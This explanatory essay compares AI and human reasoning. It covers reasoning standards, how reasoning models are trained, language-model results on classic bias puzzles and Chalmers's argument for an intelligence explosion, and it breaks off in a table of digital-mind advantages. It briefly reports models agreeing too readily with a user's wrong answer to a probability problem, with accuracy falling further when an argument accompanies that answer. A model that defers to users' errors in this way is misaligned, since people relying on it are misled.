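# Can AI reason better than typical humans, and what does it need besides more compute?

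## What better reasoning means and how current AI systems reason

Reasoning means using what one already knows to draw conclusions and choose actions. For decades computers did this mainly by following hand-written rules. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn from enormous collections of text to predict what comes next, and people now ask them questions about law, medicine, science and daily life. Some of their results are far beyond what an untrained adult could produce. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems generated in a single batch. They also hold that current models surpass people in many respects but still lack the generality of an ordinary person. Whether these systems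 reason better than a typical human, meaning an untrained adult from the general public, therefore depends a good deal on what "better" means.

### Standards of good reasoning

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "reasoning" in the broad sense given above. It classes logic, mathematics and code as formal reasoning and everyday judgement as informal reasoning, with a separate category for embodied reasoning, which depends on acting in the physical world. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning more narrowly, as reaching valid conclusions through logical principles or inference, which typically excludes automatic pattern matching.

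Much of the dispute over language models is about this exclusion of pattern matching. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that these systems work through non-human mechanisms and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring them. Burnell and colleagues test what a system accomplishes and leave open how it does so. This is a little inconsistent with ruling out pattern matching, since a score alone does not reveal the process behind it. The philosopher David Chalmers avoided the problem in *The Singularity* (2010) by stipulating that, for his argument, only behaviour counts as the measure of intelligence. One can likewise judge the quality of reasoning by the conclusions a system reaches and treat the nature of the process as a separate dispute.

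The oldest standard for good reasoning is validity. An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. For example, if everyone in the class passed and Ana is in the class, then Ana passed. But the premises may be false, so someone can reason validly and still be wrong about the world. Most everyday reasoning is also less certain. Induction means generalising from observed cases, and abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for what one sees.

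For uncertain conclusions the standard is Bayes' rule, which fixes how far a piece of evidence E should move one's belief in a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a cellar floods on 1% of nights, and a water alarm goes off on 90% of flooded nights and 5% of dry ones. The alarm sounds on 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85% of all nights, so the probability of a flood given the alarm, P(H | E), is 0.9 / 5.85, or about 15%. Someone who hears the alarm and feels 90% sure of a flood has not taken into account how rare floods are.

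Choosing actions well also requires consistent preferences. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a few pence for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money, which is worse by their own standards. Consistency is still a weak requirement, because someone can have consistent preferences and hold absurd beliefs about how to satisfy them.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims prove true. A simple way to score it is the penalty (p − a)², where p is the stated probability of being right and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a system answers seven in ten questions of a certain type correctly, it gets its lowest average penalty, 0.21, by reporting 70% confidence. Reporting 90% raises the average to 0.25. Statisticians call a score that is best on average when the stated probability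 is the true one a proper scoring rule. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a calibration test in which researchers ask a model for its chance of success before it answers, then draw many answers to the same question and compare the forecast with the share that were correct. According to the research it reviews, current models are often overconfident, and one of the later stages of training can make them more so.

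None of these standards is a good test if the reasoner has seen the answer before. A fifth standard is therefore success on new problems, which psychologists call fluid reasoning. The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best-known argument for it in 2019, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) restates it. He argued that benchmark scores measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. Burnell and colleagues accordingly want test questions to stay private. That protects against memorised answers but not against long practice on similar questions, and how different a problem must be to count as new remains a matter of judgement.

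### Faster, broader or better

When people compare a machine with a person, they often don't distinguish between how fast each works, how much each knows, and how good their conclusions are. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares intelligence with baking, where someone can be a better baker by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

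We can roughly separate differences in speed, knowledge and quality by removing the AI's advantages one at a time. If the person has a generous deadline, a gap that came from speed closes. If they can also consult a library, a gap in knowledge shrinks, and whatever remains is a difference in quality. The deadline has to be realistic, because a person with unlimited years, paper and patience could carry out any program by hand.

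Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a system that only gets faster does not become more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues also leave speed off their list of ten cognitive faculties, noting that it depends partly on how a system approaches a problem and partly on hardware and network connections. In practice, speed and intelligence are harder to separate, because a correct judgement is of little use if it comes too late, as when a self-driving car recognises a hazard two seconds after it needed to.

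Knowledge, reasoning and speed can improve separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests that psychologists give to people and scores two OpenAI models on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 8 for general knowledge, 0 for on-the-spot reasoning and 3 for speed. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 9, 7 and 3. Newer models have since replaced both. Seven of the eight points gained across these three abilities came from reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The scale is coarse, and its reasoning category includes planning and guessing other people's beliefs as well as deduction and induction, but the gain is hard to describe as the same reasoning done faster.

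### Three bars

"Better than humans" also doesn't specify which humans. The typical person is the lowest of the usual bars. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school and reporting what share of them a system outperforms on each faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", a somewhat higher bar. Genewein and colleagues set their threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

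Matching the best experts is a much higher bar. One definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires AI to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. This is demanding mainly because it covers so many tasks. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a grading scheme in which a system is "competent" at a task if it outperforms more than half of people, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99% and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is superhuman at Go but not competent at any other task.

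Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a higher standard than expert-level reasoning. Genewein and colleagues define it as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system could therefore reason better than nearly everyone alive and still fall well short of their definition.

Chalmers's terms cover a similar range:

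- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Bostrom divides superintelligence by the way in which a system exceeds people:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster.
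- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

### How developers make a reasoning model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each piece of text draws on the others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the stages in which developers turn such a network into a usable system.

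The first stage is pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, training aims to maximise the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They now use more than human writing from the web. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by software, according to the June 2026 system card reproduced in *claude fable 5*.

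Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then train it further, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human feedback, where people compare responses and training favours the kind they prefer. It may instead come from a verifier, which checks answers automatically, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers use it where correctness matters more than taste, especially in mathematics and code.

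A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example using a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately answered "sugar cube" and then fitted each line of the riddle to that answer, explaining that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. But its reasoning was flawed. The model wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well, gave a reason that counted against them, and chose the bean anyway. Because a model can reach a correct answer through a bad step, the answer and the reasoning need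 to be checked separately.

### One word problem from prompt to answer

In one school exercise, a teacher needs 3 pens for each of 29 pupils, and pens come in packs of 12. How many packs must the teacher buy? Any leading model gets this right, with or without written steps, but the exercise is simple enough for a reader to follow every step.

A base model might continue the text with another exercise about pencils, because worksheets on the web often list one exercise after another. Training on human feedback makes an answer far more likely than a second exercise. During RLVR, a verifier rewards the model if its final number is 8, and the simplest kind of verifier doesn't check the steps.

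When a user types the question into a finished system, it goes first to the harness, the software around the model that feeds it observations and controls what it can remember and do. The harness joins the question to the developer's standing instructions and passes the whole text to the model. The system then generates everything the user reads one token at a time. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

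If the model has to give the number immediately, it must multiply, divide and round in a single pass through its layers. A weak model could easily produce 7, since 87 / 12 is 7.25, which normally rounds down. A reasoning model writes that 3 × 29 = 87, then that seven packs hold only 84 pens, then that the teacher needs an eighth pack. Once the model has written "87", later passes can use it without calculating it again.

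Writing out reasoning steps takes compute. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight in use, so a model with 100 billion active weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. A bare "8" is one token. A worked solution of 60 tokens takes 60 times as much compute, and a hard problem may take tens of thousands of tokens. Developers call this inference compute, meaning the compute used while a model answers. They can also use it for repeated attempts, such as by having the model solve the problem 20 times and keeping the most frequent answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, while recent gains have come increasingly from further training and from inference compute.

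The harness can also let the model run a short program to do the division, search the web, or keep notes during a long task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each with a part of the job. These additions make it harder to tell whether the model itself or the whole system has reasoned well. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would test the system as a whole and give the people in the comparison the same tools.

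Much of this machinery may well leave the quality of conclusions unchanged. Pretraining might supply only knowledge, a longer chain of thought only working time, and a thousand subagents only more capacity for work. The advantages of digital systems that Genewein and colleagues expect to grow with compute are mostly of this kind: faster input and output, larger memory, perfect copies, and experience that one copy can pass to another. The rise from 0 to 7 on unfamiliar problems suggests that something else has contributed too. The comparison with human reasoning depends on which of these parts make a system's conclusions sounder, more accurate or better calibrated, and which only deliver the same conclusions sooner or in greater numbers.

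## People and language models on the same tests of judgement

Psychologists have studied errors of reasoning since the 1960s, mostly with short puzzles that have a known right answer and a tempting wrong one. Researchers now give many of the same puzzles to language models. The puzzles require little knowledge, and people usually answer them without time pressure, so differences in scores mostly reflect quality of reasoning.

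### How people do

The best-known puzzle about logic is the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people choose the D alone, or the D and the 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. More than 90% of Wason's subjects got it wrong, according to the magazine Nautilus. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* reports a success rate below 25% across later replications, even for students at elite universities.

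People find the same logic much easier with familiar content. In *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, Wason and Shapiro (1971) gave 16 psychology students the letters and numbers. Another 16 had to test the claim "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", with cards showing Manchester, Leeds, car and train. Two students solved the first version and ten solved the second. The difference suggests that people don't solve both by applying a general rule of logic.

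The Linda problem tests reasoning about probability. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. As a student, she studied philosophy and cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist activist? The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

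Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge how well each statement fits the description of Linda rather than how likely it is. When given only the two statements, 85% of respondents picked the second. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), who cite that figure, repeated the problem in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* and found that participants with a mild incentive to answer correctly had a clearly lower error rate. The rate also fell sharply when people could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three.

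Base-rate neglect is the mistake from the flood alarm example, giving too little weight to how common something was to begin with. The standard example is breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of the women screened have cancer, that the test detects 80% of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? By Bayes' rule:

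P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so only 8 of the roughly 103 women who test positive have cancer.

Even experts tend to give answers that are far too high. The physician David Eddy reported in 1982 that about 95 out of 100 doctors put the figure near 75%, which is close to the detection rate. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School a similar question whose correct answer was about 2%. Eleven got it right, and nearly half said 95%.

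The Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) requires a valid item to have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong, and a single correct answer that people can reach by reflecting. The most famous item asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Shane Frederick introduced the three-question test in 2005 and reported the scores of 3,428 people, who averaged 1.24 correct answers. A third got none right, and 17% got all three.

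Most of these people were university students, and some were medical experts. The typical adult probably does no better.

### Whether the errors are irrational

The psychologist Keith Stanovich found that intelligent people often make these mistakes too. In studies that he and Richard West published in 2008, students with high scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, were about as prone to several biases as students with lower scores. These included the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect, anchoring (where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself) and framing effects (where people choose differently when the same options are worded differently). Higher-scoring students did do better on other problems, including the selection task.

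Stanovich's explanation is that people taking an intelligence test are told to reason as well as they can, whereas in daily life they must first notice that an intuitive answer needs checking. He coined the word "dysrationalia" for thinking irrationally despite adequate intelligence. If he is right, high scores in mathematics or general knowledge are weak evidence of good judgement in people, and possibly in language models too.

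The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that many of these answers are errors. He judges a mental shortcut by how well it works in the surroundings where people use it, a standard called ecological rationality. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students in Chicago and Munich whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Chicago students and all of the Munich students correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego, and people hear about large cities more often than small ones, so choosing the city they recognised worked better than knowing a little about both.

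Gigerenzer also argues that people evolved to reason about counts of cases and that percentages confuse them. In a 1995 study with Ulrich Hoffrage, students solved 16% of problems like the cancer one when the numbers were percentages and 46%, still less than half, when they were counts.

A similar defence is that people misread the questions. Someone might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. Collins reproduces a good reply in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements, in a list of five, so there was no contrast to misread. The feminist bank teller was still ranked as more probable, at 3.3 on average against 4.4 for the plain bank teller (1 is the most probable). The defence is more convincing for the selection task. Wason and Shapiro themselves suggested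 that some students treated the four cards as a sample from a larger pack. In that case, finding a D behind a 3 does count as some evidence for a general claim about the pack.

A third position, resource rationality, accepts that the answers are wrong but counts the cost of thinking. A resource-rational person chooses the way of thinking s that maximises

expected benefit of the answer from s − cost of the time and effort s takes

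Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues explain anchoring as a process in which someone starts from a number at hand and adjusts it step by step, with each step improving the estimate less than the last. The person stops when another step isn't worth the time and effort, which leaves the estimate somewhat too close to the starting number. This is a reasonable account of a shopper guessing a price. It is less convincing for a doctor explaining a test result, because the patient may go on to have a biopsy, or for a language model, because a few hundred extra tokens cost a tiny fraction of a dollar.

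### Beliefs and preferences in models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions from this literature to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date. Ten questions were about beliefs, on topics such as base rates, and have answers that follow from probability theory. The other six were about preferences, mainly attitudes to risk.

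One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a sure extra $500 and an even chance of an extra $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for sure and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure gain in the first part and the gamble in the second, but both parts offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

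For the largest model from each company, the table shows how many questions of each kind it usually answered in the way described.

| Model | Preference questions answered as most people do (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs and more human-like answers about preferences than older and smaller ones did. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older model, gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five. On preferences, Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four.

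The first change is more clearly an improvement than the second is a decline. Someone who believes that a positive test means a 75% chance of cancer is factually wrong. We can only require preferences to be consistent, but Bini and colleagues require more. They count choosing the sure option in both parts of the gambling question as rational, but classify choosing the gamble in both parts as "other", even though someone who consistently likes risk would choose it both times.

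The split between beliefs and preferences also appeared in more realistic tasks. Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of a random series and asked for the next values. Small models expected recent values to persist for too long, as people do, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct. These larger models made the same mistake when they had to forecast five steps ahead. In an investment task, the larger models, like people, put more money into stocks whose price charts had eye-catching movements.

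In a much bigger study of slightly later models, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected more than 2.8 million responses. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers showed the bias being tested. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did best, and a tiny Qwen model with half a billion weights did worst. Most of the improvement from size came below 32 billion weights. Results also varied greatly by type of bias. Under 1% of GPT-4.1's answers showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, but 47% showed representativeness bias, which means judging likelihood by resemblance, as in the Linda problem.

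That last figure probably overstates how often the models are wrong. In one example from Knipper and colleagues, there are two people, an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears a shirt and dress trousers. They count it as biased to say that the well-dressed person is the therapist, because either could be. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence, and by Bayes' rule the answer they mark as biased is more likely to be right. They also count it as bias to prefer a sure 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average, but that preference is ordinary caution. The percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating a model's error rate.

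### Famous puzzles and new ones

The selection task, the Linda problem and the bat-and-ball problem appear in many textbooks and web pages, so a model may answer them from memory. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on ordinary exam questions in their original wording, in a paraphrase, and in a version that referred to the subject only indirectly. Most models became less accurate as the wording moved away from the original. In law and ethics, accuracy fell by an average of 20 percentage points between the original and indirect versions. The questions test knowledge more than judgement, and the indirect versions may simply be harder to understand.

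In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a chain of thought. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 standard exercises from a university probability textbook. It was 59% on 20 problems chosen because intuition gives the wrong answer, even though many of these need only elementary methods. The best result on these 20 problems was 84%, from GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought. When Avena and colleagues changed the story in well-known paradoxes but kept the underlying problem the same, accuracy dropped by more than 20% on average.

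One of their problems is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden" sheep worth far more than the car. The contestant wants the golden sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

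There are three equally likely starting points:

- If the contestant chose the golden sheep, the host must open the door with the ordinary sheep.
- If the contestant chose the car, the host opens the door with the ordinary sheep half the time.
- If the contestant chose the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it.

The remaining chances are 1/3 for the golden sheep and 1/6 for the car, so the first choice is right two times out of three and the contestant should not switch. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct answer to the famous puzzle but not to this one.

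This is good evidence that models sometimes match a problem to a familiar one and repeat its answer, but it doesn't show that they only do this. The models averaged 59% on problems that Avena and colleagues had rewritten or made up, far more than guessing would produce, since most of the problems had open-ended numerical answers. Avena and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. That conclusion would be more informative with a human score for comparison. They chose these problems because they mislead human intuition, and an untrained adult might well get fewer than 59% right.

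*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison between models and people on the selection task. Abe and colleagues wrote 160 new problems, half with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers and half with rules about duties, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood. The best three models were openly available reasoning models, one from OpenAI and two from the Qwen3 family. Without worked examples, these models solved 97.5% to 100% of the problems about duties and 52.5% to 70% of the arbitrary ones. Abe and colleagues put human success on the classic abstract task below 10%.

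The comparison is not exact, because three quarters of the new rules contain a "not" and nobody gave these particular problems to people. But the gap is very wide, and memory of the original cards can't explain all of it, since the models solved new problems. Like people, all the models did better on duties than on arbitrary rules, and weaker ones tended to pick whichever cards the rule mentioned. On duty rules without a "not", the smaller of two OpenAI models wrongly selected the card that satisfied the second half of the rule 45% of the time. It made this mistake 5% of the time when the second half contained a "not", so the rule no longer mentioned that card.

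### Whether longer thinking helps

Psychologists often describe two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate, and attribute many biases to the fast kind. If a chain of thought works like slow thinking, reasoning models should be less biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. There were 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Every scenario had two versions that differed only in something irrelevant to the decision, such as an arbitrary number. The bias score was

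s = k × (average answer with the irrelevant feature − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of options on the answer scale and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

The reasoning models were no less biased than the versions that answered without a chain of thought. Their average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.031 larger, a difference small enough to be chance. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly shifted answers in the same direction as it does in people, by +0.16, or about one and a half steps on an 11-point scale. Framing had the opposite effect to the one it has on people, at −0.34, making these models less cautious where people become more cautious, and vice versa. Their answers still depended on wording that should make no difference.

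This doesn't fit Bini and colleagues' finding that models' preferences became more human with each generation. Kraishan suggests that heavy training on human ratings may have pushed models past neutral into the opposite bias. Five scenarios per bias are too few to tell.

The models in the experiment also did little thinking. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 118 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason at length. Avena and colleagues, who allowed up to 40,000 tokens, found that a chain of thought helped considerably on the counterintuitive probability problems. The type of task may explain this difference as much as the length of the reasoning. A model can calculate the answer to a probability puzzle and may discover that its first guess was wrong, but it has no such check when asked how much to invest in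 a project on a scale from 1 to 11. Developers have released stronger models since both experiments, and the results may not hold for them.

### Where the biases come from

The simplest explanation is that the training text contains the biases of the people who wrote it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea. This explanation accounts well for anchoring and for how easily models handle rules about duties, but less well for the reversed framing effect, since human text should not teach a model to do the opposite of what people do.

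Training on human feedback is a second likely cause. Bini and colleagues suspect that it explains the human-like preferences, because people reward answers that match their own taste, and that more data and compute explain the more rational beliefs. They did not test this. The same training may also make models agree too readily. When Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong answer to a probability problem, accuracy fell by 11% relative to the score without it. It fell by 34% when they added a wrong answer with an argument that another model had produced.

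Other biases may come from how a transformer processes text. In most language models, attention covers only the preceding text, so the network processes the first option on a list without information about the second. Position therefore affects the calculation in a way that has no exact parallel in a person, who can look back and forth. Huang and colleagues found that three models from 2024 chose the first option in opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, where chance would give 37%. When the models compared two items, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which came first. These effects are hardly copied from human judgement, although Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for first options partly to later training.

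In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested three older models for a wider set of errors by having them decide how much stock to order before knowing demand. People doing this task order too little of high-profit goods and too much of low-profit ones. GPT-4 made the same error, and its orders were up to 70% further from the best quantity than people's were. Giving the models the correct formula did not eliminate the errors, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the architecture causes them, not missing knowledge. But GPT-4o, also a transformer, was nearly optimal in the same experiment, which suggests that training matters at least as much.

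### Asking a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues added a sentence telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. Rational answers rose by only 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions, which suggests that carelessness is not the only cause of bias. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no benefit. Adding a summary of the research on human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, made the results considerably worse, and rational answers to three questions about risk fell by about 29 points. The models may have used the summary as a guide to how to answer.

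More specific instructions have had mixed results. Knipper and colleagues found that prompts asking for objective and accurate answers reduced most biases, by up to 14.9 percentage points, but that extra detail made models more likely to blame someone's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain. Huang and colleagues greatly reduced models' preference for the first option by telling them that the order of options is unrelated to their quality. Similar warnings about judging by past examples slightly lowered accuracy on anchoring and related problems. Kraishan asked models to repeat every number in the question before answering, which reduced anchoring on all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth.

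Huang and colleagues also altered the internal activity of two models. They compared each model's activity on prompts that encouraged a bias with its activity on prompts that discouraged it, and subtracted the difference while the model was answering. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. One model kept nearly all of its other abilities, but the other, Qwen2.5-72B, lost up to 19 percentage points on general benchmarks when they corrected its biases of judgement.

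## Whether a machine could reason in better ways or only faster

Test scores measure only existing models, so they don't settle whether a machine could reason in better ways than people or could only do faster what a person could do anyway. Chalmers gives the most explicit argument that a machine could reason in better ways. He starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can.

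### The argument in three premises

Chalmers divides the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

- Equivalence: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Extension: if there is such AI, there will soon be AI+, which surpasses every human.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, or superintelligence.

He allows centuries for the equivalence premise and decades for each of the other two, assuming that no disaster, ban or loss of interest gets in the way. He doesn't count extra speed as intelligence, so a machine that had an average person's thoughts a million times faster would not be AI+.

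Chalmers supports the equivalence premise in two ways. The brain is a physical machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. In a 2012 reply to critics, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Intelligence may evolve on very few planets, but anyone who wonders about it must live on one of them, so our own existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily. The simulation argument doesn't have this problem. To reject it, a critic has to hold that something in the brain is not mechanical, or that nobody will ever manage the simulation.

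The amplification premise is the least certain. It relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first new system were instead 10% more intelligent than its designer, the next 5% more intelligent than the first, and each later gain half the one before, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above where it began. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects on what people design. Alan Turing's brain, for example, was not so different from an average one, but Turing helped to invent the computer. That is a single case, and Turing could build on the work of many other mathematicians.

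A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parallel to the intelligence explosion. If we could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, that person could train still better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts this, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the brain's capacity may limit the gains. The argument for an intelligence explosion has the same form, so we need facts about designing AI to judge whether one will happen.

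Even if one ability grew explosively, others might not grow with it. Chalmers gives programming as an example of an ability that could be used to improve itself, and accepts that it might improve without a matching improvement in solving social problems. He expects many abilities to rise together, but calls this an open question. These doubts matter little when comparing a machine with a typical human, because that comparison doesn't need the amplification premise.

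### Which methods can go past the human level

The argument for the extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain is not clearly extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still have only average intelligence. It could help indirectly, by letting researchers experiment on the simulation.

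Chalmers thinks that programming by hand, machine learning and artificial evolution can all be improved to produce better systems, although he doubted that programming by hand would succeed. With machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Language models come from machine learning, so they are the kind of system he expects to improve further. A learning method that only imitates people may be an exception, because it might level off near their ability.

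The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that the step from AI to AI+ requires only a small extension. To block that step, a critic has to claim one of the following:

- Human intelligence is already at or near the highest level possible.
- Human intelligence is at a local peak, with no easy path from systems like us to better ones.
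- Better minds are possible, but the human ability to build them stops at our own level.

Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to a limit on reasoning. Some people also reason much better than most with brains of the same basic design, which is further evidence against a ceiling at the typical level.

### What a digital mind could have that a brain lacks

Bostrom gives more concrete reasons to expect better minds. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces his list of ten advantages. Bostrom divides them into hardware and software advantages, but the table sorts them by their likely main effect.

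| Advantage | Comparison with people | Likely main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster parts | Neurons operate at up to about 200 Hz, processors at about 2 GHz | Speed |
| Faster signals | Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, light at 300 million | Speed |
| More parts | The skull and the body's energy supply limit the brain to just under 100 billion neurons | Volume |
| Reliability | People tire after a few hours and decline after a few decades | Volume |
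| Copying | A new person starts with none of the parents' memories | Volume |
| Shared goals | Members of a large human group never have exactly the same aims | Volume |
| Shared memory | People need long training to pass on skills | Volume |
| Storage | Working memory holds about four or five chunks | Volume, possibly quality |
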